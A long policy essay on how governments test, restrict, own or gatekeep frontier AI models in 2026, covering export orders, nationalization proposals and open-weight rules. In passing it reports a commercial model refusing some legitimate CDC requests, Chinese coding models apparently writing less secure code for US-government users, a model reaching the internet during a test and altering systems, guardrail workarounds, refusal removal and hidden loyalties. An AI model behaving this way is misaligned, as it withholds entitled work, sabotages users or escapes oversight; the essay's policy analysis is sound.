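Military use of a less guarded model does little to increase the risk of ordinary crime, though each copy outside the developer's control is another a spy could steal. The greater danger is to the balance of power, because the model will do anything the head of state calls lawful.

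### The government as a tester

An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers let the government examine certain models before release. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, and American open-weight models are exempt. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't create new duties for private companies unless another law allows it, so the system depends on developers agreeing to take part.

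Developers were already cooperating with the government to some extent. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview before giving anyone outside the company access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Despite this cooperation, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users three days after the model's release on 9 June.

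A voluntary system may also become less voluntary when the government is an important customer. After what happened to Anthropic in February, a developer might hesitate to refuse a government request. No law would require it to accept, but the government might punish it for refusing.

Foreign governments could learn from a published threshold which abilities worry American officials, and a developer might design its tests so that its model scores just below the line. But while the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model should have gone through the preview, or whether officials moved the threshold to help a favored company. OpenAI's undisclosed threshold for publishing gpt-oss caused the same difficulty, but when the threshold is the government's, voters also can't check what their own government is doing.

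Article 91 of the AI Act, a European Union law, lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, request documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for giving incorrect or misleading answers.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the information it received isn't enough to show whether the developer is following the law, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

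A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

This is a much better arrangement for a developer that wants to know what the government may demand and why. But it has weaknesses as a safety test. The act doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before release, so an evaluation may come after millions of people have started using it. Article 92 also doesn't mention helpful-only models, which testers need, though "technical means" could plausibly include access to one. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it wouldn't have settled the dispute over Claude Gov.

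Government testing adds relatively little risk of misuse because it needs few people. At the yearly rate of 0.1% per person assumed earlier, 30 testers would have about a 3% chance of at least one incident a year. Testing would also let someone other than the developer know what the model can do without guardrails.

The danger to the balance of power is also small as long as the testers only test. If they got Heron a month before the public did, and task length doubled every four months as in the earlier example, their model could do tasks about 19% longer than the public's best (2^(1 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.19). That small advantage would grow if officials could delay the release or pass the model on to an intelligence agency. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, the National Security Agency was starting to deploy Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the public couldn't use it at all. Anthropic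 had agreed to give the government access, and the agency may have used the model only for defense. Still, a testing agency should be separate from the agencies that want to use the models it tests, and should have to delete its copy or give up its access afterwards.

### The government as gatekeeper

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

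The government based the order on export controls, laws that let it stop sensitive technology from leaving the country. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export, which probably explains why the order covered Anthropic's staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

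The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's guardrails, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had revealed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a workaround. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in making the problem look small. But comparing Fable with other public models is the right way to judge marginal risk, and if the account is accurate, cutting off Fable took very little away from attackers.

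Anthropic obeyed the order by disabling both models for all its customers. To apply the order as written, it would have needed to know the nationality of every user, including employees of its business customers. The company called the episode a misunderstanding and said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

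The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to Axios, so access returned around the beginning of July. In the other dispute, even Judge Lin's first order, an emergency measure, came 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. A government can impose and lift a ban like the one on Fable before a judge has time to decide whether it was legal.

The directive was poorly designed to prevent misuse because nationality is a poor guide to who will commit a crime. Applied as written, it would have left Fable available to an American extortionist and taken Mythos away from a vetted security team at a European hospital. It would also have locked foreign safety researchers out of the model they were supposed to be making safe. A ban on everyone was consistent, but it also deprived defenders of their best tool.

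The power to limit access is also dangerous. An order that applies only to foreigners leaves the government's own agencies free to use the model, which moves them closer to exclusive access. A president who could issue such orders without giving evidence might use them, or threaten to, against a company that had criticized him. The orders would be harder to abuse if officials had to give written reasons and get a court's approval to extend them beyond, say, ten days.

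### The case for overruling the supplier

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, not "unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president, and Congress can cut the military's budget or change the law, but neither can vote Amodei out. If Anthropic may forbid a kind of surveillance it considers dangerous, another company could forbid the military from helping a particular ally because its owner dislikes that country. An army that relied on five models might have to follow five sets of private rules as well as the law.

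A company's limits can also hinder the military in an emergency. Michael testified that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. An officer facing a swarm of drones can't wait for a company to answer the phone. A company that grants exceptions during an emergency is also making operational decisions, even if it doesn't intend to. Anthropic says it has never wanted a role in such decisions, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

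The fear that a model will refuse legitimate government work also has a basis. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic fixed the problem with the agency's help, and nothing suggests that the company had acted in bad faith. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he argues that the military can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish one that has offered to leave and help with the move.

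### The case for letting a supplier refuse

If AI replaces the analysts and soldiers who might have refused an order, the company that supplies the model is one of the few participants left outside the chain of command. A refusal by the company's managers can partly replace a refusal by those analysts and soldiers.

This could matter for surveillance even if nobody breaks the law. Suppose an agency may lawfully collect scattered public and commercial records about citizens, and has 500 analysts who each need a week to turn one person's records into a profile. They can profile 26,000 people a year, so they have to concentrate on serious suspects. If a model can write a profile for $10, the agency can profile 330 million people for $3.3 billion under the same law, and the shortage of analysts no longer protects people who aren't serious suspects.

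Defense, business and technology leaders from both parties, with no obvious stake in Anthropic's sales, called the designation "a category error" in a letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation. They pointed out that Congress had created it for companies beholden to governments such as China's or Russia's, not for an American company that openly declined to remove safeguards.

Anthropic's refusal was a weak check in practice, though. Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract, but once Claude Gov was running, it could not find out whether the department was keeping to the old one. A developer that wants its limits to hold has to train them into the weights or get an outside inspector into a classified network. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes training in limits risky, because the majority counted it as manipulation. Few governments would accept a private company's demand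 for an outside inspector.

### Who decides what is lawful?

"All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because in practice the department's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret. A court can correct them only if someone learns what happened and has the right to sue. People who don't know that an AI system has profiled them can't sue over it, and the supplier can't help them if it doesn't see the department's requests.

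While Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the department's principle of lawful use, Hegseth was preparing to threaten the company with a ban on all business with military contractors. He then issued the ban, which the government's lawyers later admitted had no legal basis. Since the department misread its powers so badly in a public dispute, it could also misread the surveillance rules it applies in private.

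This doesn't make Anthropic a better judge of the law. It chose its two limits itself, they go beyond what the law requires, and another company might choose worse ones. Ideally, Congress would decide when the government may use AI to analyze Americans' data or fire weapons, and would require independent inspectors to check compliance. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then include limits set by elected representatives, and a supplier would have much less reason to add its own. But Congress can take years to act, while a department can sign a contract in a week. Until Congress acts, a cautious supplier's refusal leaves the decision open, which is better than settling it by default.

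### When a rival agrees

A supplier's refusal prevents a use only if the government can't get a similar model elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. Amodei told his staff in a leaked message that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". He was criticizing a direct competitor on the day he lost the customer, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight.

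The arithmetic is discouraging even if most companies have principles. Suppose four developers have models good enough for the job, and each has an independent 70% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is:

*0.7^4 ≈ 24%*

If the government punishes the first company to refuse, the others will be less willing to refuse too. If each company's chance of refusing drops to 40%, the chance that all four refuse falls to about 3%. The punishment can therefore be worth more to the government than the contract it lost, because it makes the remaining suppliers easier to deal with. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. They didn't ruin the company, and the D.C. Circuit noted that investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion after the ban. A smaller developer might not survive the same treatment.

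Refusal can still delay a government and attract attention. The department planned to take six months to replace Claude, and the lawsuits made its emails and reasoning public. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although OpenAI had taken the work. If enough of a rival's engineers object to a contract, its managers may hesitate to sign the next one.

A government that can't find a willing supplier can run an open-weight model with the refusals removed, if it accepts being several months behind the leading models. Only limits that bind the government itself would apply to that copy.

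## What would government ownership change?

A share of an AI company's profits would give a government no more control over the company's weights than it has now. To get control, the government would need votes, a veto or the weights themselves, and only some of the plans Americans debated in 2026 would have provided any of these. A national laboratory that held the weights would probably reduce misuse, because fewer people would have copies. But it would also put the strongest model and the armed forces under the same head of state.

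### From dividends to weights

| Form of ownership | What the state gets | Who runs the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares without votes | Dividends and any rise in the share price | The company | Proposed for several AI companies |
| Golden share | A veto over certain decisions | The company | U.S. Steel |
| Half or more of the votes | The power to block decisions or, with a majority, to choose directors | The company, under directors the state helps choose | Senator Bernie Sanders's bill |
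| National laboratory | All five rights over the weights | State employees or contractors | American nuclear weapons laboratories |
| Project owned by several states | Rights divided by treaty | A joint staff | Intelsat, for satellites |

Shareholders own part of a company but can't use its property. An investor with a million shares in Heron's developer can't ask for a copy of Heron, query the helpful-only version or stop a release. The same is true when the investor is a government.

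A golden share can give a government more control than a large investment. Such a share lets its holder veto certain decisions, even if it carries no right to profits. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. It has only a golden share in U.S. Steel, but the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, says the Trump administration used that share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

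Kim notes in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some people want governments to hold golden shares in AI companies, which would let them step in when public safety is threatened. A golden share in Heron's developer might let officials block the publication of the weights or their transfer abroad. Officials still couldn't run Heron themselves, so giving a government a golden share is much safer than giving it a copy of the weights.

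### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI proposed one of the weakest forms of ownership. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Other leading AI companies would do the same, and the shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each of 340 million Americans would get about $6 a year.

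Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first pitched the idea of a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. No government had asked him for shares, and he had commercial reasons to offer them. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* argues that close ties to the government could protect OpenAI from regulation. They could also lead the government to rescue the company if it failed.

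Senator Sanders wanted much more. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the shares' voting rights to block decisions that harmed the public, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion. A 5% dividend would pay $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 per American.

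Hajdari reports in *Public ownership of AI?* that Altman supported the general principle but not the 50% stake. For control of weights, though, the size of the stake matters less than the votes attached to it. At Anthropic, where the founders' special share outvotes all the others, half of the ordinary shares would give the commission only about 25% of the votes, unless the law also changed the company's voting rules.

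With full voting power, the commission would have a different problem, because it would own half of every leading AI company. A president who got seven allies confirmed could press all those companies to cooperate with him, and competition between them would no longer be much of a check. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders admires, avoids this by owning no more than 10% of any public company, as TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* points out.

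In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) proposed in August that the US government take over the two companies if they failed financially and turn them into national laboratories. Congress would oversee the research, and public bodies would run the data centers like water or electricity utilities. Schneier and Sanders argue that the models could then serve democratic values instead of shareholders.

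They also want the most important models to be "open" but don't say whether that includes publishing the weights. If the laboratory published them, anyone, including criminals, could download its best models. Keeping the weights private would mean the public owned a model that only officials could use without guardrails.

### What has happened since October

In a TIME interview published around 1 October, Trump firmly rejected nationalizing the leading AI developers (TGcom24, *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*). But when asked about buying stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By early December, neither company had announced a deal.

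The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted government stakes in roughly 20 companies in June and 41 a few months later. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* says the administration acquired them without approval from Congress. In November, Trump said he had thought about a stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*. A veto over whom Nvidia supplies would give the government power over everyone who needs chips to run models, although shares in Nvidia wouldn't give it anyone's weights.

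Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so an investigation of these stakes is more likely than a law like Sanders's. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for public ownership, which is unlikely, supporters would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override a veto.

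The plan for national laboratories depends on a collapse that hasn't happened. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalize AI companies without waiting for one. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it.

### Control without ownership

People who expect soft nationalization think the United States will rarely need to own an AI company. The industry is large and its leading laboratories are closely integrated with larger companies such as Google, so taking it over would be expensive and disruptive, and would probably drive away investors. Officials can instead add one power at a time as they become more worried. They might start by placing inspectors in laboratories, then restrict who may buy a model, then require permission for large training runs, and take full ownership only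 as a last resort.

Events in 2026 mostly fit this prediction. Besides its orders to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners, Ziady reports. In June, Trump told Axios (2026) that he might not need emergency powers against Anthropic but didn't rule them out. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalization in this broad sense has already begun, though he counts equity stakes as nationalization.

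Some companies are asking for more government control. On 30 November, Dario Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training runs and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

Soft control leaves the company with a copy of the weights, its own staff and a right to sue, all of which help protect everyone else too. Anthropic's lawsuits revealed the Defense Department's emails, and the company's engineers would probably notice if officials asked them to train a secret loyalty into Claude. If the project moved into a national laboratory, officials could classify all of it and choose who worked on it.

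### How the state could take full ownership

A president can't take over an AI company without Congress. During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A full takeover would therefore need a law, unless the owners agreed to sell and Congress had already provided the money.

The government would also have to pay, because the Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which usually means the market price. Anthropic alone would have cost about $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research and development budget at $200 billion a year, so buying Anthropic would use up ten years of it. A failed company would cost far less, which is a practical advantage of their plan.

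Senator Sanders's plan avoids paying for the shares by calling their transfer a tax. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, Cato, 2026) cites the law professor Ilya Somin, who replies that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation whatever Congress calls it. The Supreme Court has said that taxes are not takings, which gives the senator an argument. But his tax would require a small group of companies to hand over particular property, so it looks much more like a taking than an income tax does.

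Congress could also take a copy of the weights without taking over the company. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so the government would probably owe compensation for the copy too. But the company could keep selling access to its own copy, so its loss might be much smaller than the price of the whole business. This would be the cheapest legal way for the government to get an unguarded model, and perhaps the least visible to the public.

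A copy would soon fall behind unless people kept improving it, and the government can't force researchers to work for it. Schneier and Sanders would cut the highest salaries to civil service levels and let unhappy employees leave. If those employees joined a private rival, the national laboratory might not have the best model for long.

### Nuclear material after 1946

The United States has taken a whole technology into public ownership before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, and nearly all the plants that produced it. The government had to compensate anyone whose material it took. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, ran the program. The president appointed its five commissioners, and the Senate confirmed them.

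Private organizations still did much of the work. General Electric operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Congress let companies build reactors starting in 1954, but they had to lease their fuel from the government for another ten years. The government could own the dangerous part of the technology without employing everyone who worked on it. An AI law could similarly let a company train models while the government owned the weights.

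The Act also separated the people who held the weapons from the people who would use them. At first, the civilian commission kept the bombs, and the military needed the president's order to get them. This separation weakened during the 1950s as the armed forces took over most of the stockpile. A law could likewise keep a military model with a civilian agency, but the agency would face similar pressure to hand it over in a crisis.

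Plutonium is much easier to guard than model weights. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and an inspector could discover the theft of that amount by weighing what was left in the vault. A thief who copied Heron's 1.5-terabyte file would leave the original in place, so checking it wouldn't reveal the theft. The thief could also make a thousand more copies for almost nothing, while a second bomb would need another six kilograms of plutonium.

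Government ownership didn't stop the spread of nuclear knowledge, either. Spies inside the American program passed designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949. But the Soviets still had to produce their own plutonium, while a country that stole Heron would need only computers to run it. Chips are the closer equivalent of plutonium because they are expensive, physical and hard to make. A government that wanted to limit how much work unguarded models could do might learn more by counting chips than by counting copies of the models.

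### One Western project or several

Government ownership could also mean merging the leading developers into a single project. In a 2024 essay, Forethought compared this with keeping several projects and tentatively concluded that a single project would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power. It found the effects on security and on the race with China unclear.

The case for better security is that a spy has fewer places to steal from. Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance per year of losing their best weights to a foreign intelligence service. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

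*1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%*

A single project might attract more attacks and have a 15% risk, but that would still be a clear improvement. If the government instead helped protect all three companies and cut the risk at each one to 4%, the total risk would be about 12%, which is lower than the merged project's. The argument for merging therefore depends on whether the government can and will protect several companies as well as it could protect one.

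A merger would end the race between American companies, which now have a reason to skip tests when a rival is about to release a model. If three companies with equal numbers of chips merged, the combined project would have three times as many chips as each had before. It might get further ahead of China and use some of that lead to work on safety.

But Chinese leaders might respond by merging their own developers and working faster, especially if they saw the American project as a weapons program. The project's managers might also use the lead to make the model stronger. Mandatory pauses of the kind Amodei suggests could slow American companies without a merger, though neither approach would bind China.

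The effect on political power is easier to predict. A merger would remove the rivals that could check each other's models or refuse an official's request. The same people would decide what the best model may do, who gets it and who may test it. Workers would have fewer places to go if they resigned in protest.

Supporters of a single project can reply that having several companies means several chief executives who might misuse an unguarded model, and that Congress could watch one laboratory more closely than five. This is a good argument if the main worry is a rogue executive, but the head of a merged project would lack the Western rivals with similar models that such an executive has. Forethought thinks getting a well-designed version of either arrangement matters more than pushing for a merger, since a badly run single project would be very hard to correct.

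### Ownership by several states

A project owned by several states would make it harder for one president to control everything. Altman has discussed such a project with OpenAI's staff, according to Inc. Russia, citing The Information. One of his three scenarios for controlling advanced AI is an organization modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Large developers would merge into it or work under its supervision, and it would supply models to the member countries. The other two scenarios are an inspection agency, like the one for nuclear energy, and a single company that outgrows all its competitors.

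Every CERN member state has one vote on the governing council, so Germany, which contributes about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Bulgaria. This prevents a rich country from dominating, but it's hard to imagine the United States giving up its lead in AI for one vote among more than 20. CERN also does no military work and has to make its results generally available, so an organization whose main job was to keep model weights secret would need very different rules.

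Forethought has suggested Intelsat as a better model. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, and members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States began with 61% of the votes, enough to block any decision. But important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so the United States could pass them only with support from members holding another 12.5%.

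A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and reduced American power. It capped any member's voting share at 40%. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four members of the governing board, or the agreement of all but three board members, whatever their voting shares. A country with 40% could usually block a decision, but not if nearly every other member supported it.

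This would suit a country that already had the best models, because it could begin with most of the votes and promise to give some up later. But its partners would have to trust that promise. The United States couldn't run a worldwide satellite network without other countries, but a country with a powerful enough model might no longer need its partners when the time came to share control.

The weights also have to be stored somewhere. If the data center is in Texas, American police and soldiers can enter it, whatever the treaty says about votes. The members could encrypt the weights and each hold part of the key, so that nobody could load the model without the others' approval. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so the host country might still be able to take them from a running machine. Giving every member its own copy would remove the host's advantage, but a dozen countries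 would then have to protect the weights from theft.

### One owner for the army and the model

Public ownership would reduce misuse if it meant fewer people could use a model without guardrails. Suppose three companies each let 500 people query one, and each person has the 0.1% yearly chance of an incident assumed earlier. The yearly chance of at least one incident among those 1,500 people is about 78%, compared with 39% at a national laboratory with 500 users. But the laboratory might give the model to the army, the intelligence agencies and allied governments, and soon have more users than the companies did. Public ownership would also have no effect on criminals who use Chinese open-weight models.

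National ownership would increase the danger to the balance of power because a head of state, who already has soldiers and legal authority, would no longer have to get the model from a company. An election could eventually remove him, but Ackerman's comparison with a weapon of mass destruction also applies to a president who ignores the result.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes several checks that would suit a state owner. One is to give legislatures, courts and other independent bodies access to strong AI so they can examine the executive's actions. A congressional committee could use its own copy of Heron to search the laboratory's logs for signs of political surveillance. The committee would need a legal right to see the logs, and it would need to run Heron where the executive couldn't read the committee's questions or switch the model off.

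Another check is to buy from several suppliers. If the executive and Congress used the same model, both could be misled by the same hidden loyalty. This is a strong reason to keep private developers in business even if the government owns a laboratory. The state could also build rules into its models, such as a ban on helping anyone stay in office illegally. A president who appointed the laboratory's director could have those rules removed, so any change should require approval from people the president can't dismiss.

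Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that a government can own AI companies and still treat everyone fairly. It would regulate the companies, buy from them and profit from them. A public fund that held 5% of OpenAI would lose more than $4 billion if a safety rule cut the company's value by a tenth. They also worry that officials could use ownership to see what people ask chatbots, including records they couldn't otherwise get.

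The R Street Institute adds that officials would influence what models may tell people. It also expects politics to replace competition and slow innovation. The nuclear program suggests that the claim about innovation is too broad, since publicly owned laboratories advanced quickly when they had money and a clear goal. The worry about speech is more persuasive. A state that owned the most popular chatbot could, without openly censoring anyone, make it less likely to criticize the government. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization could leave Americans with a Chinese-style "social credit system" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

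Kalash thinks rules can deal with most of these problems when the stake is small. A separate fund would hold shares with few or no votes, and the ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no say in the fund. The government would get no special power over a model's answers, and the company would get no protection from lawsuits or competition law. These rules are sensible for a fund that pays dividends, but they wouldn't work for a national laboratory, because the state would own it in order to control the model. Checks on the laboratory would have to come from courts, legislators and rival developers, and Congress would have to secure them before it handed over the weights.

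## Which weights may be published, and who decides?

In the United States, developers decide which weights to publish, and no federal law requires them to test a model or ask permission first. China has proposed licenses for exporting its most advanced models and a ban on exporting the best hacking tools. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, but it doesn't approve releases in advance.

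To compare these rules, suppose Heron has 1.5 trillion weights and took 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. With its refusals removed, it can break into a simulated company network by itself, and it ranks sixth in the world on a public hacking benchmark. Its developer wants to publish the weights.

### The United States exempts open models

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied whether the government should restrict open weights. According to Toh and Jain's summary, it concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor models and act if they became more dangerous. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's report, warned that hostile countries could use open models for military and intelligence work and learn from how they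 were built.

The Trump administration's voluntary AI tests also reportedly exempt open-weight models. On 4 August 2026, the White House told leading AI companies how the tests, which Trump ordered in June, would work. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that developers would submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills, and that the government could have access up to 30 days before release. It reports that American open-weight models are exempt, though officials may review them later if their abilities improve sharply. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open-weight models are exempt too. These details come from unnamed people, and Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework.

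Heron's developer could therefore publish the weights without showing them to any official, but if it kept them private, the government would expect to test the model first.

Closed models usually gain a new ability first, so officials can test them to learn what open models will be able to do several months later. But officials can't learn from those tests whether a particular open model has caught up. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argues that formal regulation would be obsolete almost as soon as officials had finished it.

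*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, so under the exemption for open-weight models, the newer version could get less government scrutiny than the closed one.

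### Should Americans be allowed to use Chinese models?

Some American officials have considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The think tank also cites tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which three out of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told the user worked for the US government.

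That would be a good reason to keep those models away from government software, but a weaker reason to ban them everywhere, because a company can test a model's code before using it. The think tank acknowledges no public evidence of a back door planted by the Chinese state. It also cites a government study that found DeepSeek's models easy to hijack, but open weights weren't the cause, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any of those models in the same study.

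As of mid-October, the government had not added Chinese developers of open models to the Entity List over the distillation accusations. American companies need a license to supply the foreign organizations on that list. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a more selective approach, with bans on government purchases, technical defenses against distillation and support for American open models. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. Amodei does want the government to review both open and closed models before release, so the August exemption was a defeat for him.

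### China's draft export ban

In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank.

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that some would be banned from export, including AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, getting past security systems, escaping from test environments or copying itself. Others, including the weights of leading models, would need a license.

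According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model counts as leading if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on some public measure.

- By 20 October, no published Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth as many.
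- Only four models had crossed the second, among them Kimi K3. A developer could stay under it by making its next model slightly smaller.
- The third could apply to almost anything popular, because the measures include how often people use a model as well as how capable it is.

A Chinese Heron would be under the first two thresholds, but sixth place on a hacking benchmark would probably mean it needed a license. It might also be banned. The draft requires only a license for AI that finds and exploits flaws in code, but it bans AI that is highly successful at running malicious code. Heron does both, so the result would depend on which category officials chose.

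The draft is also unclear about what counts as an export. It wouldn't cover weights that are already public, so developers have a reason to publish before the rules are final. For new releases, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government promises simpler procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licenses. Colville asks whether these procedures will be a little extra paperwork or a new way to control open models. Until the rules are final, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights, according to ChinaTalk.

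*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through apps and APIs. The developer of a Chinese Heron could therefore sell access with guardrails abroad and block abusive customers, which would reduce misuse by foreign criminals. But an export ban would not stop Chinese intelligence agencies from using the model at home. It could bring them closer to exclusive access and deny foreign defenders the chance to run a copy.

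### How Chinese developers responded

By the time the public consultation closed on 15 November, developers had begun to change their releases. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship private.

The timing suggests that the draft influenced them, but it probably wasn't the only reason. Alibaba had begun keeping some of its strongest models closed more than a year earlier, and it makes money from cloud services. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, also said models would soon be able to do real harm in hacking and biology.

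If Heron's developer follows Alibaba, outsiders can't strip the model's refusals or run it privately, whereas if it follows Tencent, they can do both, but with a model that is worse at hacking. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing material on offensive hacking from the training data a good, though imperfect, balance of cost and effectiveness. Removing it may also make the model worse at defense.

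The prospect of fewer Chinese releases worries countries that rely on them. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examined what the draft means for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on another. CNAS's introduction to the article calls the draft a sign of a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. Thorbecke is less alarmed in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. She thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so now.

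Both may be right. Countries can keep the Chinese models they have already downloaded, but they can't be sure that the Chinese government will allow the next one to be released.

### What the EU exempts and still requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The act exempts developers from this requirement if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

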